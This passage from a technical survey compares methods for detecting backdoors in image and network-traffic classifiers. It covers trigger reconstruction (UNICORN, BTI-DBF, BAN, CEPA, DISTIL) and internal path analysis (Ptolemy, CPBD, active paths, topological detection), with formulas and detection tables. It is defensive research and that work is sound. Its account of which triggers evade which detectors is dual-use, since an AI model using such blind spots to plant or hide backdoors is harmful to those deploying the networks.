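The function φ converts the image into another representation, and ψ converts it back. If both leave the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. A filter or a warp changes every pixel, but in a suitable representation it may change only a small part. The defender does not know which representation the attacker's trigger calls for, so UNICORN learns φ and ψ, each as a U-Net, along with everything else:

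$$\min_{\varphi,\psi,m,p,r} \; \ell\big(t, f(\tilde{x})\big) \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$\lVert \psi(\varphi(x)) - x \rVert < \alpha, \quad \lVert m \rVert < \beta, \quad \text{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x) > \gamma, \quad \ell\big(t,\; B(r\odot A(\tilde{x}) + (1-r)\odot A(x'))\big) < \delta$$

The first constraint requires ψ to undo φ. The second limits the mask to 10% of the transformed image. UNICORN also requires an SSIM of at least 0.85, where SSIM measures how alike two images look and equals 1 if they are identical. The last constraint combines the features selected by *r* from a triggered image with the remaining features from a different clean image *x'*, and requires the network to still classify the result as *t*. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this disentanglement. FeatureRE's hyperplane uses the same idea, that the backdoor features must determine the output regardless of the other features.

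On the CIFAR-10 networks where *Neural Cleanse* did poorly, UNICORN's triggers had success rates between 95% and almost 100%. Both disentanglement and the learned transformation seem necessary. On another architecture, removing disentanglement reduced the average success rate from 94% to 65%. Adding disentanglement alone to *Neural Cleanse* raised its success rate on a filter attack only from 64% to 70%, and its detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%.

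UNICORN flags a network if it finds a trigger for any class that works more than 90% of the time. With this rule, it classified 97.5% of networks correctly in the filter test and 92.5% in the WaNet test. It took 2.7 times as long as *Neural Cleanse*. Its two U-Nets can represent many changes to an image, including some that would fool a clean network. It raised only one false alarm among the 20 clean networks in this experiment, but that rate turned out to be optimistic.

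### BTI-DBF: finding the benign features first

In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that FeatureRE and UNICORN start from the wrong end. The defender knows nothing about the backdoor features but has clean images with correct labels, which reveal the benign ones. Their method, BTI-DBF, therefore begins by looking for a mask *q* that selects benign features:

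$$\min_q \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(y,\; B(q \odot A(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\; B((1-q)\odot A(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here *y* is the image's correct class. The first term rewards right answers from the selected features, and the second rewards wrong answers from the rest. BTI-DBF then trains a generator *G*, another U-Net, to alter images:

$$\min_G \sum_x \Big[\lVert q \odot (A(x) - A(G(x)))\rVert - \lVert (1-q)\odot (A(x)-A(G(x)))\rVert\Big], \quad \lVert x - G(x)\rVert \le \tau$$

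The altered image should look like the original and keep its benign features, while its other features change as much as possible. Neither formula contains a candidate class, so one search replaces the usual separate search for each class. The defender runs the altered images through the network, and the class predicted most often is the suspected target. On CIFAR-10 the search took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

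Xu, Huang and colleagues tested whether each method identified the right target class. They trained ten networks per attack and ran each method five times on each network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 10%.

| Attack | *Neural Cleanse* | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
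| WaNet | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| IAD | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| BppAttack | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

FeatureRE did little better than *Neural Cleanse* on the triggers it was designed for. In its inventors' own experiment, it detected 18 of 20 WaNet networks, but here it identified only 18% of targets. The first figure counts flagged networks, and a detector can flag a network for the wrong class, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two groups also trained their networks separately and gave the methods different amounts of clean data.

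Every network in the test had a backdoor, which favours BTI-DBF. To decide whether a network has a backdoor at all, the defender needs a threshold for how many altered images are assigned to the most frequently predicted class.

### BAN: when the simple triggers slip through

*Neural Cleanse* found every BadNets and Blend target in that table, while FeatureRE missed some. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger failure of the same kind in tests of BTI-DBF on 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks per attack. BTI-DBF detected all 20 networks with BppAttack and 19 with IAD, but only 7 with WaNet, 5 with BadNets and none with Blend.

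They trace this to the formula for *q*, which does not limit the mask's size. If *q* equals 1 for every feature, the first term is as small as it can be, and the second term passes *B* an empty set of features, which gives poor answers anyway. The mask can therefore satisfy the objective without separating benign features from the rest. In a BadNets network with 8,192 latent features, the mask's values summed to 8,054, so it had selected nearly all of them as benign.

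Adding a penalty on the mask's size, λ‖*q*‖₁, reduced this total to 2,259 and raised detection to 90% for BadNets, 100% for Blend and 90% for WaNet. These rates do not quite contradict the perfect scores that Xu, Huang and colleagues reported, because naming the target only requires it to be the most common prediction, whereas detection requires most of the altered images to be classified as the target.

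Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that a patch affects the latent features less than newer triggers do. With the penalty in place, BadNets and Blend networks still classified images correctly from the features outside the mask, with losses of 0.26 and 0.20. Networks with the other three attacks did not, and their losses were between 2.25 and 2.80. These losses are weaker evidence for the conclusion than the detection rates are, because a blind guess among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 and the masks in those three networks left few features outside.

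Their own detector, BAN, adds a second source of evidence. It multiplies each neuron's weights *w* by 1 + δ and its constant *c* by 1 + ξ, choosing the changes that do the most damage on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\le\, \epsilon} \; \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(y,\; f(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot c)\big)$$

The limit ε keeps the changes small. In a clean network, this noise causes errors spread over many classes. In a backdoored network, the easiest way to increase the loss is often to strengthen the shortcut, so the network starts to assign clean images to the target class. This effect varied a good deal between runs, so BAN also applies the penalised mask and passes on only the features outside it, which should include those the backdoor uses. If the errors concentrate in one class, BAN flags the network and names that class.

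The table shows how many of 60 networks each method flagged, summed over the published results for three architectures. The BTI-DBF column uses the version with the mask penalty.

| Networks | *Neural Cleanse* | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
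| IAD | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

*Neural Cleanse* did better than FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF on the two simple triggers and raised no false alarms, so a defender who replaced it with one of those three would have lost some protection. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean networks, which makes its detection of WaNet less impressive. BAN did well in every row, though its inventors ran these tests. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it took about 19 minutes, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF.

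### CEPA: different changes, one shared shift

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF each train an extra network to imitate the trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that a defender can do without one. Their method, CEPA, gives every image *x* its own perturbation δₓ but asks all the perturbations to have the same effect on an inner layer:

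$$\min_{\delta_x,\,v} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Big[-\log p_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda \,\lVert A(x+\delta_x) - A(x) - v\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term raises *p*ₜ, the probability of the candidate class. In the second term, *A*(*x* + δₓ) − *A*(*x*) is the shift that the perturbation causes in the layer's features, and *v* is the shift that all images should share. CEPA sets *v* to the average shift after each update of the perturbations. The perturbations start at zero, which tends to keep them small.

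The shifts should differ from image to image when *t* is a clean class, because each image can reach *t* in its own way, whereas the backdoor provides one route to the target class that works for every image. Li, Wang and colleagues also expect the shared shift to be large, because a trigger has to outweigh the features of the image's real class. They therefore look for a class with an unusually large ‖*v*‖, or an unusually small ratio σ/‖*v*‖, where σ measures how far the individual shifts scatter around *v*.

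They tested one CIFAR-10 network per attack. These are the anomaly indices of each attacked network's target class and of the clean network's most suspicious class.

| Layer and score | Patch | WaNet | Chessboard | Blend | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, size of shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, size of shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
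| Layer 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, both scores exceed the usual cut-off of 2 for all four triggers. At layer 13, the faint chessboard pattern is no longer detected, although FeatureRE had worked best at a late layer. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest running CEPA on several layers and using the most extreme result, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the clean network already reaches 2.02 in one of its four tests. The method is also slow, taking about two hours for a CIFAR-10 network that trains in 20 minutes and about 40 hours for a network with 100 classes.

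### Does the perturbation work on other images?

The methods so far need several clean images. With only one, a search usually finds an adversarial perturbation that fools the network on that image alone. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, avoid this by making the network less sensitive to such changes before they search. Their method, SmoothInv, averages the network's class probabilities over *N* noisy copies of the image, usually 40:

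$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x + \eta_i), \qquad \min_{\lVert p \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\log S_t(x+p)$$

Each ηᵢ is random noise, and *S*ₜ is the average probability of class *t*. A planted trigger often still works under noise that disables a fragile perturbation, so the search tends towards the trigger.

Every class gets the same perturbation budget ε, so trigger size cannot identify the target class. Sun and Kolter instead add the perturbation found on one image to other images. If the perturbation was made for the target class, the network usually assigns the other images to that class too, whereas one made for a normal class barely works on any image but the first. This test correctly identified the target in all four networks they tried.

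The four networks had different patch triggers, including a single pixel. With the target class known, the perturbations SmoothInv found from one image had average success rates between 88% and almost 100% on other images. Without the smoothing step, the rates fell to between 36% and 85%. *Neural Cleanse*, also limited to one image, had rates between 0% and 16%. Sun and Kolter say that SmoothInv does not work for warps or filters, because a perturbation with a limited total size is a poor model of such triggers. Transfer between images can still be used to test for other kinds of trigger if the search can produce them.

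### DISTIL: generating the trigger with a diffusion model

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) combines the transfer test with a different kind of search, which uses a diffusion model. This network generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. It was trained on ordinary images, so its output tends to contain shapes and textures instead of the scattered specks typical of adversarial perturbations.

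For a source class *s* and a candidate target *t*, DISTIL lets the suspect classifier steer each step:

$$\tilde{\mu}_k = \mu_k + \Sigma_k \nabla_{x_k} \log \frac{f_t(x_k)}{f_s(x_k)} + \lambda_1 \eta_k$$

Here *x*ₖ is the unfinished picture at step *k*, and μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance from which the diffusion model would normally draw the next version. The middle term pushes the picture towards one for which the classifier favours *t* over *s*. The last term adds random noise to discourage fragile solutions, much as smoothing does in SmoothInv. After 50 steps, DISTIL accepts the picture δ as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to *t* with a probability above a threshold such as 0.95. Otherwise DISTIL tries again, up to five times.

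The score measures how well the candidate transfers to images *x'* from the source class:

$$\text{score}(s,t) = \text{mean}_{x'}\big[f_t(x'+\delta) - f_s(x'+\delta)\big]$$

The network's score is the highest score over all pairs, and the *t* in that pair is the suspected target. The score uses held-out images from the source class, although generating a trigger requires no real images and Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free. A faster version tries only one source per target, the class whose average latent features are least similar to the target's. This reduces the number of searches from *K*(*K* − 1) to *K*, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points in the published tests.

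On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, Mirzaei and colleagues tested 11 attacks on three image datasets. DISTIL gave the right answer for 88.5% of networks on average, 7.1 points more than BTI-DBF, which came second. BTI-DBF did slightly better against WaNet on two of the three datasets. K-Arm also beat DISTIL in three of six TrojAI rounds, by as much as 8 points, on networks whose triggers were mostly patches. In the last round, however, DISTIL reached 80.4% and K-Arm 61.7%.

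The diffusion model seems to account for much of the improvement. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced it with a direct search over pixels and gave both versions clean images, average accuracy on the six TrojAI rounds fell from about 84% to 66%.

Identifying the target class was harder than detecting the backdoor. On traffic-sign networks, DISTIL found the right target in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the attack. BTI-DBF found it in 50% to 80%, well below its results on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse found it in 20% to 65%.

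DISTIL also works on object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name its class. Mirzaei and colleagues add a second steering term that pushes the boxes towards a random corner of the image, and they add the distance the boxes move to the score. DISTIL's accuracy on TrojAI's object detectors was 63.7%, compared with 54.3% for the next best method. That is a large gain, but a scanner that is wrong about more than a third of networks is of limited use on its own.

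### What feature-space reconstruction shares with path analysis

Path analysis searches each layer for the neurons and connections that contribute most to a network's decision. It relies on much the same assumption as FeatureRE and UNICORN, that a backdoor uses a limited set of internal features that can override all the others. FeatureRE's mask resembles one layer of a path, and BAN resembles a path more closely because it disturbs neurons throughout the network.

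Reconstruction and path analysis find those features differently. Reconstruction adjusts a change to the input until the network gives a certain answer, usually checking the features of one chosen layer. Path analysis can start from the network's decisions on ordinary images and trace them back through many layers, without first producing a working trigger. It therefore doesn't need to assume what form the trigger takes, and it doesn't depend on the choice of a single layer. In CEPA, that choice determined whether the chessboard pattern was visible at all.

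Wang, Mei and colleagues considered using such internal shortcuts as a constraint in UNICORN. One existing method extracts them by building a graph of the connections between neurons and measuring its shape, which took 373 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. Computing UNICORN's disentanglement loss took 0.36 seconds. Six minutes is practical for an extraction that runs once per network, but UNICORN would have had to repeat it at every step of its search.

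## How can a class's internal path reveal a backdoor?

A path is the set of neurons and connections that contribute most to a network's decision on one input. A class path pools the paths of many inputs that the network assigns to the same class. If the backdoor's route appears in the target's class path, that path should contain neurons with no counterpart in other classes, and a defender could find the target by comparing all the class paths.

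Researchers developed most path-extraction methods to explain decisions or to catch adversarial images, which are slightly altered to fool the network. Most published measurements of class paths therefore come from clean networks. A defender can use them to learn how much class paths normally differ, but not how well comparing paths finds backdoors.

### Learning a gate for each channel

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the smallest part of a network that still gives the same answer on a given image. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, which are maps showing where in the image a certain feature appears. The method multiplies every channel by a number called a gate. All the gates start at 1, and gradient descent then adjusts them to solve

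$$\min_{\Lambda \ge 0} \; L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k \lVert \lambda_k \rVert_1$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's original class probabilities for the image *x*, *f*(*x*; Λ) is its class probabilities with the gates in place, and λₖ holds the gates of layer *k*. The cross-entropy *L* is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second term, weighted by γ = 0.05, pushes the gates towards zero, so a gate tends to stay nonzero only if the prediction depends on its channel. After 30 steps, the method selects the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave the top class unchanged. The remaining channels form the image's critical data routing path.

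On VGG-16, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, these paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. Simpler methods that repeatedly removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations had to keep about 89% of the channels to preserve the same answers. When Wang, Su and colleagues disabled the most important 1% of the channels on each path, or 0.13% of all channels, the network's accuracy fell by at least a third.

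They also found that an adversarial image's gates were similar to the original image's in the early layers, but came to resemble those of the attacker's target class in later layers. If triggered images behave in the same way, the backdoor's own neurons should be in the early and middle layers, before its path joins the target class's normal path. But when the attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a tiger cat, the change of path was hard to see because the two classes' paths overlapped so much.

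### Tracing the largest contributions backwards

Learning gates means running a new optimisation for every image. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, use the sums that the network has already computed. A neuron's value, before its activation function, is a sum of products, each one a neuron's value in the previous layer multiplied by a weight. For a neuron *p*, the method finds the smallest set *K* of these products that accounts for at least a share θ of the total:

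$$\min_{K} |K| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \in K} n_k\, w_{k,p} \ge \theta\, n_p$$

Here *n*ₚ is the neuron's value, *n*ₖ the value of neuron *k* in the previous layer, and *w*ₖ,ₚ the weight between them. If a neuron has the value 10 and its three products are 6, 3 and 1, then θ = 0.5 keeps only the first product and θ = 0.9 keeps the first two. The trace begins at the logit of the predicted class, keeps the neurons that contribute most to it, and repeats the step for each of those neurons, back to the first layer. Qiu and colleagues call the result an effective path. Khakzar (2021) found in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that pathways chosen by neuron contributions correspond to critical features of the input, which gives some independent support for selecting neurons this way.

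Each neuron is either on the effective path or off it, so the paths of many images are easy to combine. Gates are harder to combine because each can take any value from 0 to 10, and Qiu and colleagues say that gate-based paths cannot be merged directly. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that a threshold turns the gates into a yes-or-no mask, which would allow merging but discards information about how much each channel matters.

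The rule favours neurons that raise the predicted class's logit. But a backdoor can also succeed by lowering the logits of the other classes, and a trace that starts from the target's logit would miss the neurons that do this. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that paths built only from positive effects may be incomplete, and mentions a method that also tracks negative contributions.

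### Pooling many inputs into a class path

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, use nearly the same backward trace and define the path of class *c* as

$$P_c = \bigcup_{x \in \bar{x}_c} P(x)$$

where *P*(*x*) is the path of input *x* and the union runs over all the inputs that the network correctly assigns to class *c*. A neuron therefore belongs to the class path if it is on the path of even one of these inputs. Qiu and colleagues had already pooled paths in this way a year earlier. Gan and colleagues found that a class path stops growing noticeably after about 100 images, which is more than the 10 or 20 per class that many detectors allow the defender.

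They measured how similar the class paths of three networks were, using θ = 0.5 and training images.

| Network | Images | Average similarity between classes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 65.1% |

The ImageNet figures are for ten classes chosen at random. Gan and colleagues attribute the higher similarity on CIFAR-10 to the fact that several of its classes resemble each other, such as cats and dogs. The two ImageNet networks have almost the same similarity despite very different architectures, which fits that explanation. A defender therefore cannot use the same similarity threshold for every dataset and has to compare the classes within one network.

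Even that comparison can produce a false positive in a clean network. Qiu and colleagues published the similarities between all ten digit classes in LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of connections that two class paths share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The values run from 0.33 to 0.60, with the highest for the digits 5 and 8. The digit 1 has an average similarity of only 0.35 to the others, probably because of its simple shape. The median of the ten averages is 0.47, and the digit 1 has an anomaly index of about 4.4, above the usual cut-off of 2. A defender who looked for the class with the most unusual path would therefore wrongly report a backdoor with 1 as its target.

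The time needed to extract paths depends heavily on the implementation. Zhao and colleagues needed 24 seconds per image to extract effective paths from a ResNet on CIFAR-10, so 1,000 images, 100 from each of the ten classes, would take almost seven hours. Gan and colleagues report that their software version took about 51 times as long as an ordinary prediction on ResNet50. A prediction usually takes a small fraction of a second, so their version would probably process 1,000 images in minutes.

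### A small network with an extra branch

An invented network with two hidden layers and three classes shows what a comparison of class paths can detect. The first layer has neurons *a*₁ to *a*₄ and the second has *b*₁ to *b*₄:

$$b_1 = a_1 + a_2, \quad b_2 = a_2 + a_3, \quad b_3 = a_1 + a_3, \quad b_4 = a_4$$

$$z_0 = b_1, \quad z_1 = b_2, \quad z_2 = b_3 + 2b_4$$

The logits are *z*₀, *z*₁ and *z*₂. A clean image of class 0 sets *a*₁ and *a*₂ to 2, a clean image of class 1 sets *a*₂ and *a*₃ to 2, and a clean image of class 2 sets *a*₁ and *a*₃ to 2. In each case, the correct logit is 4 and the other two are 2.

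The attacker has trained *a*₄ to respond to the trigger. When the trigger appears on an image of class 0, *a*₄ rises to 3 and adds 6 to the logit of class 2. The logits are then 4, 2 and 8, so the network predicts class 2. The neurons *a*₄ and *b*₄ form the extra branch.

Tracing the paths with θ = 0.9 gives these class paths if the branch is visible:

| Class | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
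| 0 | *a*₁, *a*₂ | *b*₁ |
| 1 | *a*₂, *a*₃ | *b*₂ |
| 2 (target) | *a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₄ | *b*₃, *b*₄ |

Classes 0 and 1 share one neuron out of five, a similarity of 0.20. Class 2 shares one neuron out of seven with each of them, a similarity of 0.14. Without the branch, all three similarities would be 0.20, so the branch makes class 2 stand out.

In a real network, the branch would be a much smaller part of the path. Suppose two class paths are equally large and have a Jaccard similarity of 61.2%. If a backdoor adds 3% more neurons to one path, the similarity falls only to about 59.8%. That change would be easy to miss among the normal differences between classes. Comparing the paths one layer at a time should help if the extra neurons are concentrated in a few layers, because they make up a larger share of the path in those layers.

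### CPBD: from class paths to backdoor neurons

Wei Jiang, Xiangyu Wen and their co-workers developed the critical-path-based backdoor detector (CPBD), which uses class paths specifically to find backdoors. Wen, Jiang and colleagues had earlier published a two-page work-in-progress paper on the subject, *Interpretability Derived Backdoor Attacks Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

CPBD first reduces the network's neurons to a smaller set of key nodes, since comparing every neuron in a large network would be impractical. According to Zhao and colleagues, it extracts them in much the same way as the learned gates do. CPBD then joins the key nodes layer by layer into a critical path for each class and compares the classes to find a path that a backdoor has changed. Finally, it locates the neurons that carry the trigger. In the small network above, these steps should lead from the unusual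 path of class 2 to *a*₄ and *b*₄. A defender can then try to disable those neurons, which isn't possible with a detector that only identifies the target class.

Zhao and colleagues object that paths extracted in this way cannot be merged, because a channel can be important for one image and unimportant for another. They conclude that such methods generalise poorly. This matters for CPBD, which needs one path per class rather than one per image, although applying a threshold to the gates would be one way around the problem.

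Zhao and colleagues say that CPBD performs well, but they report no true positive rate, false positive rate or count of correctly named targets for it. They also left it out of their own experiments, which included only path methods with public code. Their judgement therefore does not show whether CPBD is better or worse than trigger reconstruction.

### Does a clean input reveal the branch?

A defender can find the extra branch in the small network only with an input that activates it. On a clean image of class 2, *a*₄ is 0, so it adds nothing to the logit and the trace leaves it out. Learned gates would probably leave it out too, because removing a channel that outputs zero reduces the penalty without changing the answer. If a backdoor's neurons respond only to the trigger, the target's class path looks normal no matter how many clean inputs the defender uses.

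The branch becomes visible if its neurons also respond a little to clean inputs. Let *a*₄ equal ℓ on a clean image of class 2. The logit is then 4 + 2ℓ, of which *b*₃ supplies 4. With θ = 0.9, the trace keeps *b*₄ as well if

$$4 < 0.9\,(4 + 2\ell)$$

which means ℓ > 0.22, or about 7% of the neuron's response to the trigger. With θ = 0.5, the value in Ptolemy's similarity measurements, ℓ has to be above 2, or two thirds of its response to the trigger. A higher θ therefore makes a weak branch easier to find, but it also adds more ordinary neurons to every class path. Pooling helps the defender because one image with a large enough ℓ adds the branch to the whole class path.

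Studies of real networks suggest that clean and triggered inputs produce very different activations. The tests behind FeatureRE showed such a difference, and *Preactivation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022) reports that the values of backdoor neurons before the activation function have significantly different distributions on clean and poisoned data. These results support the idea that a backdoor has neurons of its own, but also suggest that clean inputs may activate those neurons too weakly to put them on a path. How much the neurons respond to clean inputs probably depends on the trigger. For example, a neuron that detects a white square may react slightly to white areas in ordinary pictures, while one that detects an unusual pattern may hardly ever react. An attacker can also make the backdoor use the same neurons as normal inputs, leaving no separate branch to find.

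The problem disappears if triggered images are among the inputs. Qiu et al. and Gan et al. both build class paths from training images that the network classifies correctly. In a poisoned training set, triggered images are labeled as the target class, so classifying them as the target counts as correct. The target's class path therefore includes the backdoor's branch. This would help a defender who compares classes, but the usual defender does not have the training set. It would also make these methods less effective at their original purpose, which is to reject inputs whose paths differ from the class path. A triggered image would match the target's class path and be accepted.

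Even with a triggered image, the branch may be hard to distinguish. Zhao and colleagues found that effective paths fail to reveal an abnormal input when the network confidently assigns it to a class, because its path then resembles those of the class's normal members. A successful backdoor is likely to produce confident predictions. The study's experiments used adversarial images, images from unrelated datasets and random noise, so they did not measure how often this happens with backdoors.

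A defender with only clean inputs can instead try to activate the branch, as BAN does by disturbing the network's weights. The defender can also use trigger reconstruction to produce an input that activates the branch, then trace that input's path.

### Active paths: separating the inputs of one predicted class

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has data containing the trigger but does not know which inputs contain it. This is a much stronger requirement than that of trigger reconstruction, which usually needs only clean inputs. The data could be the training set, or it could be inputs the network has received in use, if an attacker had already used the trigger on enough of them.

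Their method relies on a property of the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. For any one input, the neurons that output zero have no effect, and the remaining ones only add and multiply by fixed weights. A connected chain of weights from an input feature through these neurons to the output is called an active path. For that input, the whole network then reduces to a linear formula for the output's value before the last activation function:

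$$h(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_j \beta_j x_j, \qquad \phi_j = \beta_j x_j$$

Each coefficient β*ⱼ* is the gradient of *h* with respect to feature *j*, and φ*ⱼ* is that feature's contribution to the output. The formula gives these contributions exactly, whereas many explanation methods have to estimate them. The coefficients can differ between inputs because each input may switch different neurons on and off.

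Høyheim and colleagues calculate the contributions for every input that the network assigns to one class. A trigger should contribute in nearly the same way each time, whereas ordinary features should vary more. They compress the contributions with kernel principal component analysis and group the inputs with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance. They treat the largest cluster as normal behaviour. For each other cluster, they find the features whose average contribution differs most from that in the normal cluster, and an analyst examines those features by hand.

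Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies records of computer network traffic as benign or malicious. The dataset contained about 1.9 million records, roughly 3% of them malicious, from simulated attacks on a small company. The classifier had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger used the time-to-live value (TTL), a counter in each packet that limits how far the packet can travel. The highest TTL in a record was normally between 62 and 64. They set it to 66 in 1% of the records, half of them malicious, and relabelled those malicious records as benign.

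Among the records that the network classified as benign, the method found two clusters. The smaller one contained 3,233 records, all with a highest TTL of 66, and only three records with that value were in the larger cluster. The highest TTL was also the feature whose contribution differed most between the clusters. In a second experiment, the trigger also changed the lowest TTL to 61. The smaller cluster again contained only triggered records, 3,143 of them, but another 430 were in the larger cluster, so the clustering missed about 12%. The difference in contributions was also smaller, and Høyheim and colleagues suggest the method may be less robust when a trigger uses several features.

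They then used the active paths to remove the backdoor. On paths that the suspicious cluster had used more than 50 times, they set to zero the weights leading from the trigger's features into the first hidden layer. This required no retraining. The table shows the percentage of malicious records that the network recognised.

| Trigger | Clean, before | Triggered, before | Clean, after | Triggered, after |
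|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TTL | 91.34 | 5.19 | 90.91 | 90.91 |
| Highest and lowest TTL | 90.91 | 0.00 | 90.91 | 90.48 |

The removal worked well in both experiments and hardly affected clean traffic. But Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, used a single simulated dataset and did not compare their method with others.

The experiments also did not test whether the method can find the target class. Høyheim and colleagues examined only records predicted as benign, because an attacker would want malicious traffic to look benign. With an image classifier that has many classes, a defender has no such clue. The defender could repeat the clustering for every class and suspect any class that splits in two, but clean classes can split as well. When Wang, Su and colleagues grouped the gate-based paths of pictures of tench, a kind of fish, one cluster showed fish from the side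 and another showed anglers holding their catch. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a backdoor from overfitting or an ordinary correlation, so someone who knows the subject has to make the final decision. An analyst can see that a TTL value alone should not be enough to classify traffic as benign, but a suspicious group of image features may be harder to judge.

### Short cuts between shallow and deep layers

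In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look at which neurons are active together instead of tracing contributions. They run inputs through the network and calculate the correlation ρ between the activations of every pair of neurons, including pairs in distant layers. They define the distance between two neurons as 1 − ρ, so neurons that respond together are close even if no weight connects them directly.

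The method then links all pairs whose distance is below a threshold and gradually raises the threshold. The neurons start out separate and merge into larger groups as the threshold rises. Loops also appear and later fill in. Suppose four neurons form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and opposite neurons a correlation of 0.3. The loop appears at a threshold of 0.1, when the neighbours link up, and disappears at 0.7, when the links between opposite neurons fill it with triangles. Its persistence is the difference, 0.6. This technique is called persistent homology, and it describes the overall pattern of correlations without depending on any single pair.

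Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet18 networks on MNIST and gave them all a mixture of clean and triggered images. In the backdoored networks, groups of neurons merged at lower thresholds on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The most persistent loops in backdoored networks often contained a link between a shallow neuron and a deep one, which Zheng and colleagues call a short cut. Such links were rare in clean networks. They attribute short cuts to shallow neurons that recognise a small local trigger and on which the deep neurons close to the output depend strongly.

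Zheng and colleagues counted how many layers the links in the most persistent loops crossed. They found markedly longer short cuts in only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks, fewer than the average difference might suggest. A defender who looked only for long short cuts would therefore miss most of the backdoors in that group.

Their detector instead combines 12 measurements of the pattern, such as the average threshold at which groups merge and the persistence of the longest-lasting loop. It also needs no triggered data. The defender takes a few clean images, changes one pixel or a small patch at a time, and runs the altered copies through the network. The measurements still differed significantly between clean and backdoored networks, although the copies were not designed to contain the real trigger. This is some evidence that a backdoor leaves signs that a defender can find without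 the trigger, but they are in the correlations across the whole network rather than in one class's path.

A small neural network uses the 12 measurements to classify a network as clean or backdoored. It learns to do this from other networks that Zheng and colleagues had labelled, so the method requires a collection of known examples, which the usual defender does not have. It also does not identify the target class. A defender could try to trace which class is supported by the particular deep neurons where a short cut ends, but the detector does not include this step.

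On four sets of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the topological detector was right for 84% to 93% of networks, while *Neural Cleanse* was right for 47% to 65%. This comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage over trigger reconstruction in general, because the backdoors worked on only one source class, a known weakness of *Neural Cleanse*. On networks from the first round of TrojAI, where the trigger worked on all classes, the detector's accuracy was 77% for ResNet50 and 62% for DenseNet121, compared with 63% and 47% for *Neural Cleanse*.

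## What is gained by combining path analysis with trigger reconstruction?

Comparing class paths can miss a backdoor whose neurons are inactive on clean inputs, and trigger reconstruction usually needs a separate search for every class. Methods that combine the two analyze the network's internals to decide where to search, then reconstruct a trigger to check what they found.

### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

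Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) based *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation) on an idea from brain research, where scientists apply a current to nerve cells and observe the effect. They run a clean image through the network, hold every neuron in one layer fixed except one, and set that neuron to a range of values. For each value, they record the logits of all the classes. This can reveal the effect of a backdoor neuron even if it doesn't respond to clean images.

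A backdoor neuron should raise the target class's logit whatever the image shows. For neuron *n* and class *c*, Liu and colleagues measure
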